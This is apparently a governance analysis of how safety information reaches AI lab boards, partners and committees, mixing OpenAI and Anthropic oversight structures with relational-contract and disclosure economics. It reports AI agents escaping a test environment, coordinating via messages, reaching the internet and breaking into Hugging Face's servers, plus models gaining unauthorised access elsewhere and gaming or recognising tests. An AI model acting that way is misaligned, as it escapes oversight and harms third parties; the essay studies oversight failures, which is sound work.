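Kolter was a defence witness, but he testified under oath that a formal committee slowed down releases at a leading lab. No one has publicly described a stakeholder meeting that did so. There is no detail about when or why the SSC asked for the delays. It could have wanted two more days to finish a test or two more months to fix a dangerous flaw. The absence of pushback is also hard to interpret, since managers may accept the committee's authority or may not have been asked for an expensive delay.

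The SSC also needs a standard for judging models, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, a published policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so the framework did not mention the SSC's power to stop a deployment. OpenAI had also planned to add safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities before any model reached that level. By early September 2026, it had classed its new model, Astra, as critical in hacking abilities without having made the update. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework, and it had paused some of Astra's training until the work met tighter security requirements. But the SSC still had to oversee Astra while the written standard was incomplete, which makes it harder to check the SSC's judgement later.

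### Who sits on the committee, and who works for it

When Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September 2026, the nonprofit had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Directors who attend the PBC's meetings hear about its problems first-hand, but nine of the ten people supervising the PBC for the charity were supervising their own decisions. The agreements require them to take annual training on their two sets of duties, which probably does little to solve this problem.

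Six of the ten also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, by the campaign's count. The chair of both boards, Bret Taylor, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots using OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which are OpenAI customers. Formal boards and partner channels therefore overlap, because some of OpenAI's directors also do business with the company. Unlike Microsoft's observer, these directors owe a legal duty to OpenAI's mission, but a director who is also a customer and wants a new model soon may find it awkward to vote for a delay.

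The SSC's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grants and general operations, and six months later it still had no chief executive. The PBC has to provide the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, but the agreement on this is private too. At the trial, Taylor said that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he wasn't really denying the SSC's role. Still, a committee with no staff has to get most of its information from the company's own safety teams, whose work it is meant to check.

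On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit added a director who could do some of that checking himself. Until 2021 Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped develop a standard way to train language models using human feedback, and he later evaluated models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the SSC, and would attend the PBC's board as a non-voting observer. He kept his government post but will recuse himself there from anything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His appointment appears to meet a commitment in the restructuring agreements to have, by late October, a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board.

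OpenAI has board observers again, since Kolter also has full rights to observe the PBC's meetings. Their position is much stronger than that of Microsoft's observer, because they can take concerns from those meetings to a committee on which they vote and which can halt a release. They also do not report to an investor.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term" and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge labs by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His presence makes the SSC more likely to ask the right questions, but by his own standard it should not reassure anyone until they can see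 what the committee does.

### What the SSC knew about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with many of its usual safeguards switched off. People at OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier, so the incident gives some idea of whether such signs are reported to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

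Most of the dates below come from two OpenAI posts, OpenAI (2026) and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The 27 June entry comes from Not For Private Gain, which quotes OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | AI agents leave each other messages and reach the internet without permission | One internal team |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advise that stopping them "was not required" | OpenAI's incident responders |
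| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes the tests | Incident leaders, who don't know about the agents' message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack | The public, but not yet who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it connects them to the attack | OpenAI's security team |
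| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and discloses its role | Hugging Face, the SSC and the public |

OpenAI says the SSC was involved in the response. On 21 July it wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new security controls and their impact, and that the committee was overseeing its review. Three days later, when other AI executives were calling for more details, it repeated that the committee was overseeing the review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 28 July OpenAI added that it would go through the completed review with the SSC and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body.

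Information therefore reached the SSC once the incident had become a crisis. It is not known whether any reached it in May, June or early July. In its longer post of 26 August, OpenAI doesn't mention the committee, but it concedes that an internal team had seen some of the activity in late May and that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the company's technical report more bluntly, as an account of several warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

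The warning most likely stopped well below the board. If the people leading the response on 5 July did not know what their colleagues had seen in May, they could hardly have told the directors about it. Toner and McCauley described different failures, in which senior managers allegedly knew things and did not tell the board. More voting power would not have helped the SSC here, but requiring staff to tell the committee whenever a model escaped from its test environment might have.

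The SSC's power to halt a release was also poorly suited to this danger. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release review would not have caught it. The SSC also oversees model development and could presumably have asked for tighter controls on testing, but only if it had known about the tests and considered them part of its remit.

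Not For Private Gain went further than OpenAI, arguing that the break-in was foreseeable and avoidable and marking OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. OpenAI's own admissions support much of the first claim. The second is more speculative, because staff can honestly misjudge a danger without putting profit first. The campaign also questioned whether the SSC was exercising robust oversight, but acknowledged that it did not know whether the committee had played any part in the events. Outsiders cannot distinguish a committee that never heard the warnings from one that heard them and did nothing.

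OpenAI paused some of its training and was still holding back its largest planned run in late August, which suggests that somebody with authority took the incident seriously. It did not say whether the SSC had asked for this or managers had decided on it themselves. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation, but it covered the models' behaviour, not what directors knew. Kolter had still not commented publicly on the incidents by 10 September, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report. By then OpenAI had deployed Astra, a release over which the SSC had the final say.

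A later dispute raised doubts about how freely staff can warn the SSC. OpenAI fired three safety and alignment employees, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. A week later they appealed to the SSC in an open letter. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they denied being the source of a press leak. This is only their account, but the SSC has no staff of its own, so it depends more than most boards on employees who are willing to bring it bad news.

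### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to protect its mission by changing who picks its directors. In September 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Christiano was one of the first trustees. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. At first it could choose one of five directors, and this was to grow to a majority as time passed and the company raised more money.

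The Trust does not approve models itself, so it affects safety mainly through the people it appoints to Anthropic's board. It chose Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, in May 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. In April 2026 it added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority. All three are experienced executives, and Narasimhan comes from an industry in which regulators decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. But none of them became known for work on AI safety, so they probably depend on Anthropic's staff to explain the technical risks.

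The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy required managers who decided to deploy a model after assessing it for dangerous capabilities to share the decision and the supporting reports with the board and the Trust before deployment. The trustees could not veto the decision, but they could later replace directors who had handled it badly. This gave them more power than a partner with a right to be consulted, but less than the SSC, which could stop a release.

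Under the 2023 arrangements, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The co-founders' special share also makes it unclear how far a board majority chosen by the Trust could go against the co-founders' wishes.

There is good evidence that the Trust has appointed directors, but very little evidence of what those directors have done for safety. No public testimony comparable to Kolter's describes Anthropic's board delaying a model, though Anthropic has not been through a similar trial. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Neither the trustees nor the directors they chose appear to have said publicly when they learned of this.

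## When does an unwritten agreement hold without a court?

OpenAI's outside directors learned of important events late, although they had a legal right to ask about them. A partner at an informal briefing has no such right. The lab may have an understanding with the partner that it will report serious safety problems, but the partner can't sue if the lab stays quiet. The lab might still keep its word if it would lose more by breaking it. Economists call this kind of understanding a relational contract, an informal agreement "sustained by the value of future relationships" (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001, *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*).

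### Doing business without lawyers

Companies rely on such agreements all the time. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) draws on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from six law firms and 43 companies, nearly all with plants in Wisconsin. The companies planned their most important deals carefully, but they often did other business on a brief letter or a handshake, even when the risks were serious. Buyers and sellers also exchanged order forms with contradictory small print that neither side read. One packaging maker checked its orders from five days in each of four years. Depending on the year, 59.5% to 75% of them had no agreed terms or no binding contract, even though the company could not resell packaging that carried a customer's design.

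These businesses seldom sued each other. Under contract law, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller its expenses and lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked about this expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses, such as scrapped steel. "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business", one of them told him. Sellers wanted repeat orders, and both sides knew purchasing agents and salesmen gossiped. Some buyers sent report cards to a supplier's top management.

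Macaulay called his findings preliminary and warned that his sample might be biased. His explanation also depended on conditions that an AI lab may not meet. Buyers could test most manufactured products against a specification, which left little room for honest disagreement about whether the seller had delivered what was promised. It is much harder to test whether an AI model is safe. Companies were also more likely to want detailed contracts when a broken promise could do great harm. Macaulay expected an airline, for example, to insist on legally enforceable obligations from the company that built its aircraft. A promise to report dangerous flaws in a model resembles the aircraft contract more than a packaging order, because breaking it could also do great harm.

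### When breaking a promise doesn't pay

Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, describes agreements in which each party decides for itself whether to continue. A party stops if and only if it would gain more by stopping now than the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. No outsider decides whether a party has violated the agreement or sets the damages.

The parties therefore need something to lose. A supplier who expects no profit from future business has no reason to protect it (Malcomson, 2010, *Relational Incentive Contracts*). The supplier must also expect the business to last. If both sides know which deal will be the last, neither has a selfish reason to behave well in it. That removes the reason to behave well in the deal before it, and so on back to the first. In practice, though, players often cooperate in the early rounds of games with a fixed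 end (Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser, 2023, *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts*). Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs to 2032, but the two companies have rewritten their agreement several times, so neither can be sure when the relationship will end.

In the 1990s, economists began to study how such promises work alongside formal contracts. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) presented an early model. The three economists later wrote in *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation* (Gibbons, Baker and Murphy, 2022) that they got the idea from Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer that paid its workers a fixed rate per piece plus a discretionary bonus for dependability, quality, ideas and cooperation. A court can count pieces but would struggle to measure cooperation, so the workers had to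 trust the company to pay the bonus.

Write B for the bonus and r for the interest rate per period. Write G for how much more the company and the worker gain together in each period than they would under their next-best arrangement. The company can credibly promise the bonus only if

B ≤ G / r

The left side is what the company saves today by refusing to pay the bonus. The right side is the present value of gaining G in every future period, which is the most the company could lose if trust broke down. At an interest rate of 10%, a gain of 3 per period can support a bonus of up to 30.

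### A lab that has promised to report safety problems

The same reasoning applies to a lab that has promised to tell its partner about safety problems. The figures in this example are invented.

In each period, the lab earns s = 10 more from the relationship than from its best alternative, and a safety problem arises with probability q = 0.2. Telling the partner about a problem lowers the lab's payoff by c = 30, perhaps because a launch slips or the partner demands an expensive fix. If the lab conceals the problem, the partner finds out with probability p and ends the relationship, which reduces s to zero. The discount factor is δ = 0.9, so the lab values 10 in the next period as much as 9 today.

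A lab that always tells its partner earns, on average, s − qc = 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4 per period. The relationship is therefore worth

V = (s − qc) / (1 − δ) = 4 / 0.1 = 40

Now suppose a problem has just arisen. If the lab discloses it, the lab pays 30 and keeps a future worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 today. If it conceals the problem, it saves the 30 but has a probability p of losing the 36. It will disclose only if

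c ≤ p × δ × V

| Case | Value of the relationship (V) | Expected loss from concealment | Cost of disclosure | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner always finds out (p = 1) | 40 | 36 | 30 | Discloses |
| The partner finds out half the time (p = 0.5) | 40 | 18 | 30 | Conceals |
| p = 1, but better alternatives cut s to 8 | 20 | 18 | 30 | Conceals |
| p = 1, but the discount factor falls to 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 30 | Conceals |

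In the first case, the promise barely holds. It would fail if the partner's chance of finding out fell below about 83%. It is also sensitive to the lab's other options. Cutting s from 10 to 8 halves the value of the relationship, because the lab still expects to spend 6 per period on disclosure. OpenAI's alternatives presumably improved when Microsoft lost its exclusive rights. A lower discount factor can mean that the lab is less patient or that the relationship is more likely to end for some unrelated reason.

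The promise is weakest for the problems that are most expensive to disclose. Suppose the lab discovers an unusual flaw that would cost 50 to disclose because it would have to withdraw its main product. The lab would lose only 36 by concealing the flaw, even if the partner were certain to find out, so it conceals it. Gibbons, Baker and Murphy describe a related result from their unpublished work on alliances, in which two companies that can't sustain the ideal agreement may still manage a weaker one that excuses a company from cooperating when it is most tempted not to. A lab and its partner might similarly settle into an understanding that covers modest problems but not the most expensive ones. A flaw that is expensive for the lab isn't necessarily dangerous to the public, but one serious enough to stop a major release may well be both.

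### Evidence from roses and roads

Real companies seem to keep promises more reliably when they have more to lose. Some of the best evidence comes from Macchiavello and Morjaria's study of Kenyan rose exporters, which Gil and Zanarone (2015) describe in their review of the field, *On the Determinants and Consequences of Informal Contracting*. The exporters had no formal contracts with their regular foreign buyers and could have sold the same roses at auction instead. When auction prices were high, an exporter who still delivered to a regular buyer gave up money. The most an exporter had ever given up this way was a minimum estimate of what the relationship was worth.

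Violence then broke out in part of Kenya after an election. It became more expensive for exporters there to supply all their buyers, so they had to choose among them. They were more likely to keep their promises in the relationships that Macchiavello and Morjaria had estimated to be more valuable. Outside the violent area, the researchers found no link between a relationship's value and an exporter's reliability. This fits the theory, because exporters there had little reason to break their promises.

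Another study in the review covers ten years of auctions for California road contracts. Contractors bid lower when the state was due to offer more projects over the following year, because those projects made their relationships with subcontractors more valuable. Past work together mattered only if future contracts were at stake. Microsoft and OpenAI's long history may therefore matter less than what each still expects from the other.

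Neither study is about safety, and both concern promises that are fairly easy to check. A buyer knows whether the roses have arrived, but a partner that hears of no safety problems can't easily tell whether there were none or the lab didn't disclose them.

### Would the partner find out in time?

The rose buyer's position is close to p = 1. An AI lab's partner is probably well below that, even with engineers inside the lab, though it is hard to say by how much. A company can miss a problem even in its own systems. OpenAI's security team took more than a week to connect the company's own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, and that break-in was much more visible than a worrying test result.

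Delay weakens the promise even if the partner always discovers concealment eventually. If the partner in the example is certain to discover it but does so two periods later than before, the lab keeps the benefits of the relationship in the meantime, and its loss falls from 36 to 0.9³ × 40, or about 29. That is slightly less than the 30 it saves, so it conceals the problem.

The partner also has to know how much the lab needs it. In *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012), Marina Halac studied a relationship in which one side's outside option is secret. If that side also has the bargaining power, it wants to make its alternatives look worse than they are so that its promises seem more credible. It can then break them later. A lab privately negotiating with another cloud provider would have a similar reason to look loyal, and its partner might go on trusting it after the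 promise was no longer worth keeping for the lab.

### Would the partner punish the lab?

In the example, the partner always ends the relationship when it catches the lab. A real partner may hesitate because doing so would hurt it too. A public break with OpenAI, for example, would probably reduce the value of Microsoft's large stake in the company. If a partner discovers 90% of concealed problems but acts on only 80% of those, it punishes the lab for 72% of the problems it conceals. The lab's expected loss is then about 26, which is too small to make it keep its promise.

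Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India had a similar problem, with the roles reversed. Microsoft ran the test without approval from the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI, and there is no public sign that it faced any consequences. OpenAI was badly placed to punish Microsoft because it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power.

A partner can sometimes punish a breach without leaving. According to Fahn and colleagues, the economist Jonathan Levin showed in 2003 how two parties can keep working together after a breach on terms that leave the offender no better off than if they had separated. A cloud company might, for instance, charge more for servers or demand a larger share of revenue. This threat is more believable than a threat to leave because the partner gains from carrying it out. It is weaker if a long contract has already fixed the prices.

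Rewards can also help. In Malcomson's account, cooperation depends on how much the two companies stand to gain together, since either can pay the other to cooperate. Suppose the partner in the example pays the lab 10 for each problem it discloses, perhaps as extra computing time to fix it. Disclosure now costs the lab only 20, and the relationship is worth (10 − 0.2 × 20) / 0.1 = 60. Even if the partner would discover only half of all concealed problems, the lab expects to lose 0.5 × 0.9 × 60 = 27 by keeping quiet, which is more than the 20 it would save, so it discloses. The partner must also have enough to lose that it keeps its promise to pay.

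Having several partners could also make a lab more honest. In Gil and Zanarone's model, informal agreements work better in a network where everyone stops dealing with a company that cheats one member. Suppose two partners are each worth 10 per period to the lab and both would leave if it concealed a problem. If one disclosure still costs 30 in total, the relationships are together worth 140. Even with a 50% chance of discovery, the lab's expected loss from concealment would be 63, more than the cost of disclosing. This is a reasonable argument for OpenAI's plan to brief a group of partners and investors. But the members have to share information and act together, and the threat is weaker if one partner would take over the business that another gives up. Disclosing a problem to two competitors may also cost the lab more than disclosing it to one.

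### Promises of speed and silence

All this assumes the partner wants to hear about safety problems, but the same pressure can support any promise that both companies find profitable. Telser applied his theory to sellers deciding whether to collude. Members of an illegal cartel can't sue a member that cuts its prices, so their agreement has to enforce itself. Gibbons, Baker and Murphy remark that most doctoral microeconomics textbooks long treated collusion as the leading example of a relationship between firms.

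Suppose the lab has instead promised its partner not to tell a regulator about safety problems. A problem arises in one period out of five, and staying silent costs the lab 30 in expected fines. With the other figures unchanged, the relationship is worth 40, and the lab risks 36 by reporting if the partner is sure to find out. Since 36 is more than 30, the lab stays silent. A stronger relationship would make it more willing to do so.

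Promises of speed or silence could harm the public, yet they may be easier to enforce than promises of candour, which could protect it. If a lab misses a launch date, its partner knows immediately. If the lab breaks a promise of silence by reporting to a regulator, the regulator may question the partner, though a confidential tip might not lead to questions. A lab that conceals a safety problem tries to leave nothing for the partner to notice. The chance of detecting a broken promise is therefore likely to be high for speed and silence but low for candour.

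The two companies also don't need to count harm to anyone else. If early warning of a flaw would save the partner 20 and cost the lab 30, they are better off together without a disclosure promise, even if the flaw could cost the public far more. A partner might still want the warning because it fears lawsuits or damage to its own reputation. But the theory doesn't imply that investors will ask for safety, and how often they have done so is a separate question.

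### What counts as a safety problem?

Even a partner that wants to know about safety problems may define "safety problem" differently from the lab. In *Deals That Start When You Sign Them*, Gibbons (2022) distinguishes credibility, which is whether to believe a promise, from clarity, which is whether both sides understand it in the same way. Gibbons argues that most formal models assume clarity from the start.

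Gibbons illustrates the difficulty with a psychology experiment in which children saw three things, such as a cow, a chicken and some grass, and chose the two that belonged together. One child might pair the cow with the chicken because both are animals, while another might pair it with the grass because cows eat grass. Both answers are sensible, but two companies that sorted events this differently would soon disagree about what they had promised.

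People could classify many events at AI labs in more than one way. If a model finds a loophole in a test, an engineer may see a badly written test while a safety researcher sees a model that cheats. OpenAI's incident responders, for example, saw no need to stop the company's hacking tests in June 2026. If they sincerely thought the suspicious activity was minor, a promise to report "serious" problems would not have made them report it.

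Misunderstandings also make it harder to punish real concealment. A lab caught withholding a problem can say it didn't think the problem was serious, and the partner may be unable to tell whether this is true. If the partner punishes every such case, it will sometimes ruin a good relationship over an honest mistake, but if it accepts the excuse, the lab can use it again.

Macaulay had already described this problem in the 1960s. One lawyer was tired of hearing clients say "We can trust old Max" when the difficulty was reaching an agreement that both sides understood. Engineers at another company ordered expensive machines with careful instructions on how to build them but forgot to specify what the machines must be able to produce. A lab could make a similar mistake by promising to run certain tests without agreeing which results it must report.

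Experience helps, but Gibbons warns that even people who have worked together for years may struggle to explain their understanding to newcomers or disagree among themselves when circumstances change. An AI lab is likely to face both problems, because staff move between companies and each new model can do things the last one couldn't. A lab and its partner could prepare by agreeing on which of a set of hypothetical incidents the lab would have to report. This would give them something close to a known standard, though others couldn't use it unless the lab or its partner published it.

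A company can still break a clear promise. Microsoft presumably understood the Deployment Safety Board's process, which it had helped set up, when it went ahead in India.

### Can written terms strengthen a promise?

A lab and its partner can rely on both a contract and trust. Watson (2021) writes in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* that almost all contracts rely on both outside enforcement and self-enforcement. Judy Lewent, then chief financial officer of the drug company Merck, told Gibbons, Baker and Murphy that in its best deals the company "put the contract in a drawer" and relied on the relationship it had built with its partner.

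Written terms can nevertheless undermine trust. In their 1994 model, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy found that a good enough formal contract can make every informal promise impossible to sustain, including promises that would have worked better than the contract. A company that breaks its word can fall back on the contract, so it has less to lose. Suppose the lab in the example also has a written supply agreement worth 2 per period, or 20 in total, that would continue after a breach of the informal one. Even if the partner always discovered concealment, the lab would lose only 0.9 × (40 − 20) = 18.

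The huge contracts between AI labs and cloud companies may make unwritten safety agreements harder to enforce. If Anthropic's contracts oblige Google and Amazon to keep supplying computing power, as they presumably do, neither company could easily cut Anthropic off for concealing a safety problem. Either could still refuse to invest more or to offer better terms later.

Formal terms can also strengthen an informal promise. In the 1994 model, this happens when the contract alone is too weak to keep the two sides together, because improving it then makes the relationship more valuable without giving either side a better fallback. A written term can also make concealment riskier. If the right to inspect test results raised the partner's chance of discovering a problem from 50% to 90%, the lab's expected loss from concealing it would be about 32, just enough to keep it honest. If the chance stayed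 at 50%, a penalty could also work, but the lab would need to owe 24 in damages if caught, since 0.5 × (36 + 24) = 30.

Gibbons cites the legal scholars Gilson, Sabel and Scott, among others, for work on formal contracts that support relationships in this way. For an AI lab, such a contract might fix the dates of safety briefings, name the people who must attend and require the lab to bring its test results. It would not need to define every possible danger. The two companies could still judge what the results meant, but the lab would find it harder to leave out an awkward test.

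Some evidence suggests that companies turn to written terms when trust is under strain. One study in Gil and Zanarone's review covered 22 film distributors that supplied a single Spanish cinema company. Films that had already done well in the United States were more likely to have a formal contract. The company collected the ticket money first, so it had more to gain by cheating on a hit. Another study found that large American companies were more likely to give their chief executive an explicit employment agreement when the company's future was uncertain. Both findings suggest that a partner should put its most important safety terms in writing, because a lab is most tempted to conceal its worst problems and few industries are less predictable than AI.

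It is less clear whether written terms usually strengthen informal promises or replace them. Gil and Zanarone found in 2015 that several predictions about how the two interact still lacked clear evidence. They mention one study in which long-term partners wrote more detailed contracts for developing technology, which suggests that written terms and informal promises can increase together. But the contracts may have been more detailed only because companies that trust each other take on more complicated projects.

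Who controls what can matter as much as the wording of a contract. In their 2001 paper, Baker and his co-authors considered a supplier that makes a part for a manufacturer in return for a promised bonus. If the manufacturer owns the equipment, it already owns the part and can refuse to pay the bonus. If the supplier owns the equipment, it may threaten to sell the part elsewhere. Whether the promise holds can therefore depend on who owns the equipment, so the two companies should choose the arrangement that leaves them less tempted to cheat.

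A lab faces a similar choice about how to share test results. If it sends them to its partner automatically, it has little chance to hide a problem, but a partner with its own AI models might be tempted to misuse the information. If it only describes the results at a briefing, its secrets are safer, but the partner has to trust its account. An independent auditor could reduce the lab's temptation to hide problems and the partner's temptation to misuse results, provided the lab could not easily replace an auditor whose findings it disliked.

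Microsoft's observer seat may have supported its informal understandings with OpenAI even though it carried no vote. An observer could compare what managers told the board with what they told Microsoft. If the seat had raised the chance of discovering a concealed problem from 70% to 90%, the lab in the example would have faced an expected loss from concealment of about 32 while Microsoft held the seat and about 25 afterwards. That drop would have been enough for the lab to switch from disclosing problems to concealing them. The real effect was probably smaller, because Microsoft kept its regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and the outside directors were poorly informed.

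A director's right to information is more durable than a partner's. Gibbons, Baker and Murphy describe the authority a boss gives a subordinate as "loaned, not owned", because the boss can take it back. Similarly, a lab can tell its partner less in informal briefings once it finds another source of money or computing power, whereas a director keeps the right to ask for documents.

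## Does safety information get through in private meetings?

A lab's managers can refuse to give a partner documents that a director could demand. But they may tell the partner more in conversation, because people often speak more freely to someone who can't fire them. At OpenAI, an outside director learned in a hallway about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, which Microsoft had known about from the start.

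### Why a chief executive might tell a partner more

Adams and Ferreira (2007) studied this kind of candour in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. In their model, a board both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but also makes it easier for the directors to intervene. An independent board monitors more strictly, so the chief executive may tell it less. Shareholders can therefore sometimes do better with a board that is friendlier to management.

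In a simplified example with invented figures, a chief executive who knows of a safety flaw in a new model must decide whether to tell the board. Good advice about the flaw is worth 10 to the executive, and losing the launch would mean a loss of 40. A friendly board would stop the launch 10% of the time if it knew. The executive would lose 4 on average by telling it, which is less than the advice is worth, and so tells it. A strict board would stop the launch half the time, which raises the average loss to 20, so the executive keeps quiet.

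A partner without a vote can't stop the launch, so the chief executive has even less to fear from telling it about the flaw. But candour protects the public only if somebody acts on it. In the example, the friendly board hears about the flaw and stops one launch in ten. The strict board isn't told, so it stops none unless it finds the flaw itself. The partner also stops none, although it is told everything and its advice might help the lab fix the flaw.

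Real partners are more threatening than this. A cloud company can refuse to invest more, delay its own products or use what it learns to improve a competing model. The more a partner could hurt the lab after hearing bad news, the more reason a chief executive has to be as guarded with that partner as with a strict board.

Adams and Ferreira also considered two-tier boards, which separate advice from supervision. A lab could try something similar by taking advice from a partner and leaving supervision to a strict body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. But the committee learns nothing from the chief executive's conversations with the partner unless the partner passes on what it hears. A chief executive who expects the partner to do so will probably stop speaking candidly.

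Strict directors can also learn by gathering information themselves. *Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) presents a later model in which a friendly board communicates better with the chief executive, while an aggressive one has stronger incentives to do its own research, such as reading through binders of data before a meeting. Helen Toner did something like this when she asked for the paperwork on GPT-4's safety reviews. A partner can do it only if its contract gives it access or its staff work inside the lab.

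### How vague a reassurance can be

Candour also depends on whether the lab and its partner want the same thing. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed what economists now call cheap talk, meaning messages that carry no direct penalty for the sender and that the listener can't check. In their model, one person knows a fact and another has to decide what to do about it. The further apart the two people's interests are, the less the listener can learn, even in the best case.

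Suppose a lab has found a flaw in a model, and its partner must decide how long to delay a product that uses the model. A fully informed partner would choose a delay between 0 and 100 days, depending on the flaw, and every length in that range is equally likely. The lab always wants a delay 10 days shorter than a fully informed partner would choose.

The lab can't credibly give an exact figure, because it wants a delay 10 days shorter than the flaw deserves. If the partner believed the figure, the lab would report a flaw that deserves a 40-day delay as one that deserves 30. The partner would learn to add 10 days, and the lab would then go lower still. The lab can credibly report only broad categories, and with a 10-day gap there are at most two. It calls a flaw "minor" if it deserves a delay of less than 70 days and "serious" if it deserves more. The partner responds with the average delay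 for each category, 35 or 85 days. For a flaw that deserves exactly 70 days, the lab would like a delay of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so it has no reason to prefer either word.

A flaw that deserves 5 days and one that deserves 65 therefore get the same description. If b is the gap between the two companies as a share of the whole range, the greatest possible number of categories is the largest whole number N for which

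2N(N − 1)b < 1

| Gap between what the lab and the partner want | Most categories the lab can credibly use |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 5 |
| 5 days | 3 |
| 10 days | 2 |
| 25 days or more | 1, so the partner learns nothing |

The partner should take the word "serious" more literally than the word "minor". Calling a problem "serious" goes against the lab's interest because the lab wants a shorter delay, and for the same reason it might describe almost any problem as "minor".

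This model covers a single conversation. A lab that expects to deal with the partner for years may disclose more, because being caught concealing something could end the relationship. Documents also help, since the partner can check them.

Companies with shared interests can discuss safety problems more precisely, but their decisions are not necessarily safer. If a lab and its partner both want to launch quickly, the lab can describe a flaw in detail without fearing that the partner will demand a long delay. They may then agree to a delay of five days when the people the flaw could hurt would have wanted sixty. Very candid discussions between partners may therefore be a sign that neither will object to a quick launch.

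### When silence gives the lab away

Safety information may be more likely to get through when labs share documents. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) separately showed that a company may disclose even bad results if it can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Suppose a safety test gives scores from 0 to 100, with higher scores being safer. If a partner assumed that silent labs scored 50 on average, any lab with a score above 50 would show it. The partner would then expect silent labs to have scores between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so labs that scored above 25 would show theirs too. This continues until only a lab with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by disclosing it.

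This argument holds only if the partner understands the score, can check it and is suspicious when it is missing. Disclosure must also do the lab little harm, which may not be the case when the partner is a competitor. Most importantly, the partner must know that the lab has a result to disclose.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that bad news can stay hidden when the listener isn't sure there is any news to share. A silent lab might be hiding a bad score, or it might not have run the test. If all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely and the partner thinks there is a 50% chance that the lab ran the test, the lab can hide any score below about 41. Even if the partner is 90% sure, the lab can hide scores below about 24. So even a little doubt about whether a test took place lets the lab hide its worst results, the ones the partner most needs to see.

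A lab could remove much of this doubt by agreeing with its partner in advance on which tests it will run and when. The partner would then notice a missing score. But the agreement can't cover accidents that nobody expected, so the partner can't learn much from the absence of accident reports.

### Why a worry gets lost on the way up

Some safety information is hard to disclose even when everyone wants to. Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information: Hard and Soft*, describe hard information as usually numerical, easy to pass on and likely to mean the same thing to the sender and the receiver. Soft information usually comes in words and needs interpretation, so it depends much more on context and on the person who gathered it. Most information lies between the two. Turning a soft judgement into a number usually loses some of the context.

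Stein (2002), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, argued that small, decentralised firms have an advantage when decisions depend on soft information, while hierarchies do better with information that people can easily write down and pass on. For example, a bank's loan officer may believe that a small borrower is honest but have no way to prove it to head office. If head office makes the lending decisions, the officer's impression can't count for much, so the officer has less reason to get to know borrowers.

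AI labs face a similar problem. For example, a tester might think a model behaved suspiciously well during a safety test, as if it had recognised the test. The tester might tell a team leader, who might then mention "some uncertainty" to a safety executive. By the time a finance chief briefs the investors, the slide may show only that the model passed. The warning can be lost without anyone lying. If testers learn that only scores reach decision-makers, they also have less reason to look into vague worries.

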